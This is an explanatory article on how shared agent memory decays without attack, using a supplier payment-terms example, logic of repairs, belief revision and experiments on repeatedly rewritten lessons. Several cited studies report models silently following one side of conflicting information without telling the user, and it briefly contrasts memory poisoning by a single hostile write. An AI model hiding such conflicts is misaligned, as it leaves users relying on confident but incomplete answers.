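# Slow corruption of long-term agent memory through contradiction and vocabulary drift

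## How agent memory works and how it decays without an attack

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's accounting software. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent interprets an instruction, selects an action, observes the outcome and updates its state before acting again. Many agents also have memory, which is information they store outside the model's weights and read again in later sessions. Slow corruption is the gradual loss of reliability in this memory through many small changes that each look sensible, without an attacker or any single bad entry causing it.

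A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything newer has to reach the model through its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every session begins with a fresh window. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a debugging assistant with no memory, which works out the layout of the same codebase again each Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

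Developers could train new facts into the weights instead, but each fact needs another round of training, as Du points out, and is hard to find or delete afterwards. New facts can also distort old ones. Most deployed agents therefore use an external store that people can inspect, which can also improve performance. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers replaced an active memory system with a model that had only a long context window.

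### The memory cycle

Du writes the relation between an agent and its memory as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x and reads from its memory M with the function R. Its policy π, usually a language model with a prompt, then chooses an action a in light of the agent's goals g. The function U updates the memory based on its current contents, the input, the action, the result o from the environment, and any reward signal r. Because stored entries influence the agent's actions, and those actions influence what it stores next, an error in memory can spread to new entries without further outside interference.

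The memory cycle has four steps. First, the agent writes an entry during or after a task. The entry may be an episode, which is the raw record of one interaction or task, or a single fact that the model has extracted from an episode. Some systems write entries according to fixed rules, such as saving a summary after a set number of turns, while others let the model decide what to save.

Some systems then consolidate their memories, using a language model to rewrite episodes or older notes into shorter, more general notes. If a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, the model might combine the three episodes into one line giving the user's preferred format. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a commercial version, whose announcement SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May. A model reads an existing store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then produces a second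 store with duplicates merged and stale or contradicted entries replaced by the latest value. The original stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic says the feature is needed because a store accumulates "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries" over many sessions. This is a vendor's account of its own product and gives no rates, but it describes ordinary use without an attacker.

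Retrieval selects entries for the current task, commonly by some mix of how closely an entry matches the question, how recent it is and how important it seemed when the agent wrote it. The selected entries go into the context window, where the model uses them to answer or act.

None of these steps requires anyone to check that an entry is true, or still true. Researchers have also paid less attention to checking entries than to writing and retrieving them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, coded 435 works by the stages of the memory cycle each touches. Of these, 269 touched on retrieval and 200 on writing, but only 87 touched on validation (checking an entry before the agent relies on it) and 27 on rollback (undoing the effects of a bad entry). They present the corpus as an overview rather than a complete count, so the proportions are rough.

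### Forms of store

The simplest store is a raw log of episodes, which keeps everything, including the noise, and grows with each interaction. Text notes are shorter and people can read them, but *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that prose mixes facts with explanations, hypotheticals and retractions, so the model has to interpret a note again each time it reads it. Its interpretation can change from one reading to the next.

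A vector database stores each entry as a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and returns the entries nearest to a query. This works for millions of records, but an entry's similarity to the query doesn't show whether the entry is still true.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a predicate and a value. In (Norden Ltd, payment_terms, 30 days), the predicate payment_terms names the relation between the company and the number. Triples form a graph because the value of one can be the subject of another. The graph's ontology is the agreed set of classes, predicates and rules that define what the entries mean. If it defines payment_terms as the number of days from the invoice date, every agent can read the number in the same way.

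Zep, a company that sells agent memory, publishes an open-source graph engine called Graphiti that has all of these parts. Graphiti also keeps the raw episodes, and every derived fact traces back to one of them. Such a trace is called provenance, the record of where an entry came from, when, and which entries derive from it. Graphiti uses a language model to extract entities and relations and needs no handwritten schema. This makes it quick to set up, but it also lets a team start filling a graph before agreeing on a list of predicates.

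Most production systems combine several of these forms, and more than one agent often writes to them. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can work on the same store at once, and an audit log shows which agent and session each memory came from. Claude Tag, the company's assistant for workplace channels, shares what it learns in public channels across the whole workspace, and anyone in a channel can change that channel's memory.

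### The Norden example

Suppose a manufacturer buys parts from a supplier, Norden Ltd, and its agents share one memory store. In March a purchasing agent reads the signed contract and stores (Norden Ltd, payment_terms, 30 days). In June an accounts agent processes an invoice for an unusually large order. The letterhead reads "Norden" and the invoice allows 45 days, so the agent stores (Norden, invoice_due, 45 days). In August, during a consolidation run, a model infers that both entries describe the same supplier and summarizes the two different periods as "Norden has flexible payment terms."

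The March and June agents copied correctly from genuine documents, and the August summary fairly describes a supplier that has granted 30 days once and 45 days another. A reviewer who checked any one of these writes when it was made would probably have approved it.

In September, an employee asks when a Norden invoice dated 1 September is due. If the agent looks up payment_terms for Norden Ltd, it finds 30 days and answers 1 October. If it searches for wording close to the question, it probably finds invoice_due and answers 16 October. If the August note ranks first, it may reply that there is no hurry. The answer depends on which entry the agent happens to retrieve, and all three answers can sound equally confident.

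Trusting the newest entry does not settle what Norden's terms are, although Du recommends it as one of several safeguards and Anthropic's consolidation feature has a similar latest-value rule. The newest entry here is the August note, which contains no number. Of the two triples, the rule would pick the June one, which is right if Norden has changed its standing terms and wrong if the 45 days applied to one large order. The dates cannot show which is the case, because they record when an agent wrote something down. *Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes a timestamp, which is an attribute of a memory, from the interval over which a fact holds.

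*Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes graph stores that keep both valid time, when something was the case, and transaction time, when the system recorded it. When new information shows that a fact has changed, such a system adds an end date to the old entry instead of overwriting it, which preserves the history. This would have helped with Norden only if the June agent had known how long the 45 days would apply, and if the system had identified "Norden" and "Norden Ltd" as the same company and invoice_due and payment_terms as the same relation.

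### Four slow processes

Four separate processes are at work in this store, and they call for different remedies.

A stale fact is an entry that was true when an agent wrote it and is no longer true. An entry can go stale without any change to the store. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign. It can also still look highly relevant to the question. For example, an old address matches a query about where someone lives as well as the new one does. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* warns users that entries a few weeks old can describe a repository, an owner or a convention that no longer exists. The March triple may be stale in this way. If no agent had read the June invoice, the triple would be just as stale, but there would be no entry beside it to raise a doubt.

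Memory can also contain contradictions, which are pairs of entries that cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. Staleness is a common cause, but two sources can also disagree on the day they are written. Contradictions accumulate because adding an entry is much easier than finding every older entry that conflicts with it. Anthropic warns that when two instructions in Claude Code's files conflict, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a gate that rejects any new entry that contradicts a protected set of core facts. They concede that a strict gate would also reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. With the March triple in the protected set, a gate that detected the conflict would have kept the 30 days and rejected the 45, whichever was correct.

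Rewriting loses detail and sometimes distorts it. In Du's example, an agent handles 50 interactions a day and summarises as it goes, so after a week its 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of compression. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first round but disappear by the third, because it came up only once. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a user's remark about liking mild spicy food becomes "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. Both examples are hypothetical, though Du says the first mirrors problems reported in deployed chatbots and coding assistants.

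The August note drops both numbers and turns two specific terms into a general trait of the supplier. It may also drop the link to the contract and the invoice. Ding and colleagues find that the dominant consolidation methods flatten provenance, so an agent can no longer tell where a fact came from when someone challenges it. An employee can use the store to get back to the documents only if the note has not replaced the original episodes.

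Vocabulary drift is a change in the names that agents use for things and relations, and it takes two forms. In naming drift, one concept comes to be stored under several names. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads "User prefers dark mode" and has to invent a predicate for it, which could be ui_preference, display_mode, prefers_dark_mode or dark_mode_enabled. In the Norden store, both the company's name and the predicate vary in this way. A simple check that looks for two values under the same subject and predicate therefore misses the conflict, because it finds only one value under each pair.

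In meaning drift, one name comes to stand for different concepts. Suppose a third agent, which sends payment reminders, stores (Norden, invoice_due, 12 days) in October. It means that 12 days remain before payment is due, whereas the June agent used the same name for the full 45 days the supplier allows. The same check now raises a false alarm, since both entries can be true. Definitions written in advance help only if they are distinct. Zep advises developers against overlapping definitions for their custom types because its system matches a type by its description, not its name.

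### How this differs from memory poisoning

Security researchers study memory poisoning, a different problem with a similar outcome. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* defines poisoning as starting with a single hostile write, which can then influence an agent's behaviour for a long time. Lam and colleagues class it as a safety failure, separate from gradual rewriting and from facts that have become outdated. A patient attacker could produce the same symptoms as slow corruption, so the symptoms alone do not prove that a memory store decayed without an attack.

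The difference matters most for detection and repair. A poisoned store contains an entry that should never have been there, and an investigator with good provenance records can in principle find it and remove it along with everything derived from it. A filter for hostile input might also catch it. In the Norden case, such a filter would have correctly passed all three writes. There is also no entry whose removal would fix the memory. Deleting the March triple may discard the standing terms, deleting the June triple may discard the current ones, and deleting the August note brings back the disagreement it hid.

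## What logic and probability predict

Deleting any single entry would not repair the Norden store. Logicians and database researchers studied stores like it for decades before language-model agents existed. Their results show what follows from a contradiction and how many ways there are to remove one.

If both agents had used the same names, the store would contain (Norden, payment_terms, 30 days) and (Norden, payment_terms, 45 days). These triples alone would not contradict each other, because a supplier could offer two periods. They would contradict each other if the ontology added a rule that each supplier has only one standing payment term. Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* that the facts and the ontology can each be consistent alone but inconsistent together.

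### Why one contradiction is enough

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, a result called the principle of explosion. In the first triple, Norden's terms are 30 days. The second triple and the one-value rule together imply that they are not. Since an "or" statement is true whenever one half is, the first triple implies that the terms are 30 days or Norden is bankrupt. But the terms are not 30 days, so Norden is bankrupt. The same steps prove that Norden is not bankrupt or, in the example from *Qiana* (2026), that Elvis is alive.

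A reasoning program that applied these rules in full could no longer separate true statements from false ones, even about suppliers unrelated to Norden. Some logics, called paraconsistent, block the explosion. *Qiana* describes a formalism that does so inside a context, such as one person's beliefs. Romeo can believe both that Juliet is dead and that she has a pulse, without this implying anything about an unrelated person such as Elvis. An agent's memory could similarly record the contract's 30 days and the invoice's 45 days as claims from two sources. That would keep the contradiction from affecting unrelated conclusions, but it wouldn't settle which period applies.

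### What a language model does instead

A language model reads the few memory entries that retrieval puts in its context window, rather than deriving everything that follows from the whole store. The conflict over Norden therefore does not affect its answers about other suppliers. When a question does involve the conflict, models often follow one side without mentioning the other.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models on problems with a starting fact, five if-then rules that led from it to a conclusion, and a premise that contradicted one of the intermediate steps. The expected answer was "Indeterminate". Seven instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, scored zero or almost zero and usually answered "True". Nine reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps first, scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Most of the models could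 follow a chain of 128 rules almost perfectly when nothing contradicted it, so length was not the difficulty. However, the prompt did not include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, so some models may have interpreted the task differently. In classical logic, both "True" and "False" follow from those premises. In a similar test in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o stopped at an explicit contradiction in 56% of the questions and carried on deducing in the rest.

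Models also fail to report conflicts they can recognise. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models that had been instructed to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the two were compatible, models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of responses. During ordinary tasks, only 7% of responses stated that the personas were incompatible, and half mentioned no tension at all. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports a related gap for documents that contradict what a model learned in training. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts more often than the other four models tested.

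The closest case to Norden is an experiment in *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026), which put two documents with incompatible answers into the context window of a very small Qwen model. Even when the prompt asked it to disclose disagreement, the model did so in only 35% of cases. Assefa and Cho could tell almost perfectly from its internal activations which document it was about to follow. The signal for whether it would mention the conflict was weaker and appeared in a different layer.

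Many of these models are small or have since been superseded, so the strongest current ones may do better. Even so, the failure differs in kind from explosion. A language model is more likely to give one plausible number, whereas a logical reasoner would derive 30 days, 45 days and everything else, which someone would soon notice.

### Conflicts and repairs

A minimal conflict is a set of statements that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The Norden conflict consists of the two triples and the one-value rule. Researchers often assume that the ontology is reliable and look for errors only among the facts, which are far more numerous. Under that assumption, the rule stays and one of the triples must be removed.

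A minimal repair is a set of deletions that makes the store consistent and includes no unnecessary deletion. (Many papers, such as *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026), use "repair" for the store that remains, but the number of repairs is the same either way.) Norden has two minimal repairs, each of which deletes one triple. Deleting both triples would also remove the contradiction, but one of the deletions would be unnecessary.

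Now suppose that the store contains n such pairs and no entry belongs to more than one. A repair has to delete at least one entry from each pair, and a minimal repair never deletes both. It therefore makes one two-way choice for every pair, and the number of minimal repairs is

2 × 2 × ... × 2 = 2ⁿ

Ten contradictory pairs have 1,024 minimal repairs, and thirty have more than a billion. Every minimal repair deletes one entry from each pair, so preferring the fewest deletions doesn't narrow the choice. If exactly one entry in each pair is true, choosing by coin toss would get five of ten pairs right on average, but would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

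The correct repair may not be among these. Both triples may be true, but the March one may need an end date, or the June one may apply only to a single order. Or large orders may have their own standing terms, in which case the rule is wrong. Nentidis and colleagues describe repairs that change only part of a fact, such as reversing a triple in which a person belongs to a robot. They also list ways to choose among repairs, including asking a person, ranking sources by reliability and looking for outside evidence. All of these add information that the contradiction does not contain.

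### Answers that hold in every repair

An agent may have to answer a question before anyone has chosen a repair. Inconsistency-tolerant answering leaves the conflicting entries in place and reasons over the possible repairs. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) defines three versions. The best known, AR, accepts an answer only if it follows from every repair. IAR is more cautious and uses only the entries shared by all repairs. The brave version accepts an answer if it follows from at least one repair.

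Suppose the store also records that Norden invoices in euros, and no other entry contradicts this. All three versions then return the currency. For the payment period, AR returns no number, while the brave version supports both 30 and 45. Under AR, a payment on 1 October for the invoice dated 1 September still counts as on time, because the invoice is due on 1 October in one repair and on 16 October in the other. This does not follow under IAR, because neither payment-period triple is in both repairs. *Consistent Query Answering for Existential Rules with Closed Predicates* (2024) gives a similar either-or question that has an answer under AR but not under IAR, though the two give the same results for single facts in the setting it studies.

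This caution means that one wrong entry can block a correct answer. Even if 30 days is correct, AR does not return it while 45 days is also in the store. If 20 out of 1,000 suppliers have two recorded payment terms, AR still answers for the other 980. But facts that change are the most likely to acquire second values, and they may also be the facts that agents most need to look up.

AR can also be slow to compute. Even for very simple ontology languages, the problem is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. IAR is sometimes easier, because a program can set aside every fact that appears in a minimal conflict without going through the repairs. For the one-value rule, the program can do this quickly by grouping the triples by subject and predicate and ignoring any group with more than one value.

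### Belief revision

Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes its three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it.

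AGM sets out postulates, or conditions that any rational revision should meet. If K is the agent's set of beliefs, p is the new claim and K∗p is the result of the revision, the main ones are:

- **Success:** K∗p contains p.
- **Consistency:** K∗p contains no contradiction, provided that p could be true.
- **Minimal change:** K∗p contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, p and what follows from them. If p conflicts with nothing in K, the agent also keeps all its old beliefs.

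When the accounts agent learns of the 45 days, the success postulate requires it to store the new period. The consistency postulate then requires it to give up either the 30 days or the one-value rule, but the postulates do not determine which one. Because the new claim conflicts with an old belief, they also do not guarantee that unrelated beliefs, such as the currency, survive. AGM leaves these choices to a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief, and Almeida and Casals note that the theory offers little guidance on where the ranking should come from. Exact revision is also intractable in the worst case.

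AGM's belief sets, which contain everything that follows from their members, don't fit an agent's memory well either. Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, consider them a poor match for documents and prefer belief bases, which contain only the sentences someone has written down. Agent stores are closer to belief bases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, AGM guarantees that deleting a belief and later putting it back restores all the original beliefs, but belief-base models do not. If an agent deletes the March triple along with a payment schedule based on it, putting back the triple will not bring back the schedule.

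The success postulate is harder to defend because it requires the store to accept the newest claim, whatever its source. Suppose that in November an agent scans some old files and reads a 2019 contract that gives Norden 14 days to pay. Success would require the store to adopt 14 days as the payment term, and consistency would then require it to drop the later figures. A defender could fairly reply that the agent has learned only that the 2019 contract gave 14 days, which is true and conflicts with nothing. But then the model has to keep that context when it turns the document into a claim, and many agents store only the bare triple (Norden, payment term, 14 days), without the date or source.

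Other theories allow an agent to reject new claims. An agent that follows them avoids the November error but can make the opposite one, keeping the 30 days after Norden has really changed its terms. Martin and Van Durme's system, which updates documents, flags conflicts for a human reviewer. Their experiments had no reviewer, so the system left out conflicting claims and kept the existing text. Choosing between the old and new claims depends on how reliable each source is, and they describe that as an open problem.

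The right response to the invoice also depends on whether Norden's terms have changed. Researchers distinguish revision, in which an agent learns more about a world that has stayed the same, from update, in which the world has changed. If the terms were always 45 days, the March triple was a mistake and the agent should remove it. If they changed in June, the triple correctly records the spring terms and should stay in the history.

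*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the consistency requirement to several agents, so that every agent whose beliefs were consistent before a revision still has consistent beliefs after it. This applies to each agent separately, so it does not keep a shared store consistent. The purchasing agent can consistently believe the figure is 30 days while the accounts agent believes it is 45, and if both write their beliefs to one store, the store becomes inconsistent.

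Researchers have only begun to apply these ideas to agent memory. In the joint statement *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026) propose that a store should accept an update only if the store's facts and ontology remain consistent, though they add that a consistent store can still be wrong. They also write that belief revision has not yet been connected to language-model agents, but *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) had already presented a commercial memory architecture based on it in March.

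### Truth maintenance

In 1979, before AGM, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each conclusion with a justification listing the beliefs used to derive it. If one of those beliefs is withdrawn, the program follows the justifications forward and withdraws every conclusion that has no other support. It can also trace a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it.

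Suppose an agent uses the June triple to schedule Norden's payments for day 40, then uses the schedule to forecast the company's cash for October. An employee later concludes that the 45 days applied to only one order. If the system recorded the reasons for each entry, withdrawing the June triple as a standing term also withdraws the schedule and the forecast. The system marks them as unsupported without erasing them, so it can restore them if the employee turns out to be mistaken. Otherwise, the forecast stays in memory even after the triple is withdrawn.

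Much of what agents store is derived from other entries, so truth maintenance suits agent memory in one respect that AGM neglects. Several recent memory systems withdraw dependent entries in this way. However, the method cannot identify which assumption is false, and it works only if the recorded reasons are complete. Each step in a logical program uses a known list of premises, but a language model may draw on anything in its context window. If a system retrieves 20 entries and records them all as reasons for a note, withdrawing any one puts the note in doubt. If it records only the two that the model cites, it may miss another that the model used.

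### Small errors over many writes

Logic describes the damage once a contradiction exists. A simple probability model from *Attention Is Not Retention* estimates how soon a store's vocabulary will break. Suppose that each write has a probability p of using an inconsistent name, and that the writes are independent. A single write is then clean with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all T writes are clean is

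(1 − p)ᵀ

After 50 writes, the vocabulary has a 95% chance of being fully consistent at p = 0.001, but only a 36% chance at p = 0.02. That chance drops below half after about 690 writes at the lower rate and 35 at the higher one. The paper gives the lower rate as an upper limit for a store with a fixed list of predicates, and reports measured rates well above 2% when models chose their own names.

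The writes are probably not independent, because the same model with the same prompt tends to repeat its choices. If 50 writes come in five batches of ten similar documents, and each batch is either entirely clean or entirely broken, then at p = 0.02 the chance of a fully consistent store rises from 36% to 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The expected number of broken entries is still one, but broken entries now come in groups of ten. Switching models could have a similar effect on every later write. Agents that read earlier entries may also copy the names in them, which spreads both good and bad names.

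The model also leaves out cleaning. If each broken entry has a probability r of being fixed during any later write, the expected number of broken entries levels off at p/r, which is two when p = 0.02 and r = 0.01. Without cleaning, the expected number grows by one every 50 writes at the same p.

A single break may not affect an agent's answers, either. After 50 writes at p = 0.02, an average of 49 entries are still sound. A logical reasoner needs full consistency because one contradiction anywhere makes all its answers unreliable, but a language model that needs three entries to answer a question depends only on those three. If breaks are independent, all three are sound with probability 0.98³, or 94%, and this does not fall as the store grows. The 36% chance that all 50 entries are sound is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will answer wrongly. It indicates how soon a store is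 likely to contain at least one error that someone would need to find.

### How naming drift hides contradictions

The Norden example so far has assumed that both agents used the same names, but in the original store they used different ones. Under the one-value rule, if a store contains (s, p, v) and (s, p, w), then v and w must be equal. The original triples, (Norden Ltd, payment_terms, 30 days) and (Norden, invoice_due, 45 days), differ in both s and p, so they do not violate the rule.

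This result is correct, because the store's contents allow Norden and Norden Ltd to be two companies, and invoice_due and payment_terms to be two different relations. A contradiction follows only if someone adds that the companies are the same and that the relations mean the same thing. The minimal conflict then has five members instead of three: two triples, the rule and two statements of identity. If either statement of identity is missing, the store is logically consistent, but the disagreement remains.

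A checker may miss a contradiction even when the graph records that two names refer to the same individual. Nentidis and colleagues discuss a fast checker that divides a graph into one small piece for each individual and examines the pieces separately. Their example has three triples: Bob is a person, Bobby belongs to a robot, and Bob and Bobby are the same. The checker misses the conflict because no single piece contains all three triples.

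Every method in this section depends on finding the conflict first. If the conflict goes undetected, AR would report 30 days as certain for Norden Ltd because no repair is needed, and a gate that rejects inconsistent updates would accept the June triple. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) explains the AGM postulate that the wording of a belief should not affect the revision, but this covers only wordings that the logic already treats as equivalent. If the beliefs use two unrelated names, an agent following minimal change would keep both beliefs.

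Naming drift also creates contradictions. *Attention Is Not Retention* proposes a store that identifies each fact by its subject and predicate, so that a new value replaces the old one. If the new value arrives under another name, the old one stays in the store and both count as current. Deletion can fail in the same way. *The Agent That Remembers What You Took Back* (2026), a blog post, describes a store that records a user as "vegetarian", as someone who "doesn't eat meat" and as someone who ordered the veggie option twice. When the user says that they were never vegetarian, an overwrite replaces one of these entries and leaves the other two.

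A checker that relies on matching names will find about qC contradictions and miss the rest, where C is the number of real contradictions and q is the chance that two conflicting entries use the same names. If subjects match 90% of the time and predicates 80%, and the two are independent, q is 0.72 and the checker misses about 28 of every 100 contradictions. If agents split evenly between the predicate names `payment_terms` and `invoice_due`, two entries will share a predicate only half the time.

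As names drift apart, q falls, so the number of alarms can fall while contradictions accumulate. A checker raises about 36 alarms with 40 contradictions and q = 0.9, but only about 30 with 60 contradictions and q = 0.5. Someone who watched only the alarms would conclude that the memory had improved. If a developer then merged the duplicate names, the number of alarms would jump to 60, although all the contradictions existed before the merge. A wrong merge does create false contradictions. If a merge treated the October entry of 12 days remaining as another payment term, the checker would report a conflict with the 45-day term, and a minimal repair would delete one of two true facts.

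## Experiments on memory that is rewritten again and again

Contradictions and naming drift can damage a memory store even if every entry keeps its original wording. Consolidation adds another source of error because the model rewrites the entries, often working from its own earlier rewrites. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this. In it, agents turned completed tasks into written lessons, updated the lessons many times, and used them on further tasks.

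### One pass or many

Most of the tests used five environments. In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores in a text-based world, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In ScienceWorld it does simple science experiments, in WebShop it finds and buys products, and in AppWorld it uses code to operate everyday apps. ARC-AGI Stream, which the researchers built, consists of grid puzzles of six known types. The agent sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and writes a program that applies it.

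The researchers compared three ways of consolidating the same episodes. In the one-pass condition, the model reads all the episodes and writes its lessons once. In the grouped condition, it does this separately for each type of task, and the researchers combine the results. In the streamed condition, episodes arrive in batches and the model updates its existing lessons after each batch, as an agent in daily use would have to. Since the episodes are the same, any difference in how useful the lessons are must come from how the model consolidated the episodes.

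Agents might still learn bad lessons because their own attempts were bad. To rule this out, several experiments used only successful demonstrations or, for the grid puzzles, programs known to be correct. If lessons drawn from correct solutions mislead the agent, consolidation must have introduced the error.

### How far performance fell

On ALFWorld, agents scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower with streamed lessons than with lessons written in one pass, and grouping by task type worked better than pooling everything. On WebShop, the memory came from Agent Workflow Memory, which turns episodes into step-by-step routines. The success rate was 0.64 with routines from 8 examples but 0.20 with routines from 128, no better than with no memory.

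A good starting memory did not prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful ALFWorld episodes, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times. A Qwen model solved 41 of 48 test tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 with none. In the final memory, 21 of the 38 lessons opened with the same advice about using a desk lamp, which was relevant to only 8 of the 48 tasks. GPT-5-nano's weakness probably explains part of the decline, but a team that gives background consolidation to a cheaper model would run the same risk.

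The clearest test used 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them ten times, updating its lessons after each puzzle with access to the correct solution. With the resulting lessons, it solved only about 54% of the puzzles, compared with 18 or 19 of the 19 when it used lessons from a single pass. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body and tables give it as the accuracy.)

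Part of the fall from 100% is probably a selection effect. The researchers picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved, and a model whose answers vary from run to run will usually do worse on a second attempt at such puzzles. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed ones, so the harm from streaming itself is closer to 14 points than to 46.

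They also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. Mean accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the stream and 38.5% after ten. The no-memory figure may be a little too high, again because of how they chose the puzzles, but that can't explain the drop of almost 17 points between the first pass and the tenth.

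Some early damage also does not show up in the average. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs. After one trip through the stream, the lessons had left it unable to solve 11 of them in any run, although its mean accuracy had barely changed. For the mean to stay at 55.1%, its success rate on the other 22 must have risen to about 83%.

In another experiment, four models managed their own memory through the coding agent OpenCode. They could inspect, revise and delete any of it, and the researchers tested them on 50 puzzles at intervals over 400 steps.

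| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores peaked within the first 128 steps and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below their scores without memory, GLM 5.2 ended level with its score, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its score. The declines from the peak are probably somewhat exaggerated, because ten points is only five puzzles here and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

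The decline appeared in all seven published systems tested. Each fell from its peak in at least one setting, though some falls were tiny. One of them was ACE, whose designers chose incremental updates specifically to avoid this kind of collapse, according to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026). On AppWorld, ACE lost 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the score by less than four points, so prompt length does not explain the decline. An automated search for a better prompt recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt instructed the model to treat its lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

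### Which part of an update does the damage

A streamed update could go wrong in three ways. The model may lose information when it first compresses an episode into a lesson. The older lessons it reads during the update may bias how it interprets the new episode. Or it may damage the older lessons by editing them. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues streamed the same puzzles in the same order and changed only the information GPT-5.4 received and the actions it could take at each update.

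| What the model could do after each puzzle | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the episodes, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Without any memory, accuracy was 38.6%. The researchers call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table only partly supports this. Forbidding it while leaving the old lessons visible raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Hiding the old lessons as well raised it by another 20 points, so bias from earlier notes looks like the larger problem when the model updates after every puzzle.

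With batches of eight puzzles, hiding the old lessons no longer helped. The researchers suggest that a bias has less chance to build up over 50 updates than over 400. Hiding the lessons is also impractical, because a model can't avoid repeating lessons it isn't shown. The store grew to nearly five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context window.

The loss from first compression is the remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6%. The actual loss may be smaller, because the 76.6% comes from episodes stored as working code. Episodes described in ordinary language scored 70.4%, almost the same as the lessons.

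Letting the model delete lessons as well as add them raised accuracy from 50% to 64%, and from 56% to 66% with batches of eight, so deletion did not do the same harm as rewriting. A deleted lesson can't mislead the model, and the remaining lessons keep their wording. This result may not carry over to facts. Lessons about similar puzzles overlap, so some can be deleted without losing much, but if an agent deletes the only record of Norden's 45 days, no other entry replaces it.

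Updating the memory less often also helped. With rewriting allowed, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 43.2% when the model updated the memory after every puzzle and 59.0% when it did so after every 32. Accuracy also did not decline steadily over the run with the larger batches, so the damage is not inevitable, though accuracy stayed well below the level reached with the raw episodes.

### What goes wrong in the notes

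The first failure is wrong grouping, in which the model merges episodes that do not belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles, covering all six types, ten times and ended with a single lesson, which was to find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out what was inside. This method works for one type of puzzle. On a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour, the model looked for a frame, hollowed out the contents and produced an empty grid. It failed all ten test grids with this memory and passed all ten without memory.

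The model could tell the six types apart, since it eventually built a clean collection covering all of them when it was free to keep raw episodes. But that took 568 examples, and in the forced condition it had to write a lesson after every eight.

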